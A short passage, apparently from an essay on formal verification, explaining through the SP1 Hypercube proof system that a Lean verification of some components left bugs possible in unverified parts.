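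A proof may also cover only part of a system. SP1 Hypercube produces cryptographic evidence that a program ran correctly, and in October 2025 its developers announced a project to verify all of its core components, called chips, in Lean. The system still had a bug. Gunton (2026) explains in *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube* that the verification established strong security properties for only certain parts of the system. Anyone using the inequality to evaluate a "formally verified" product would therefore need to count the faults in the unverified parts, which the proof can't catch.
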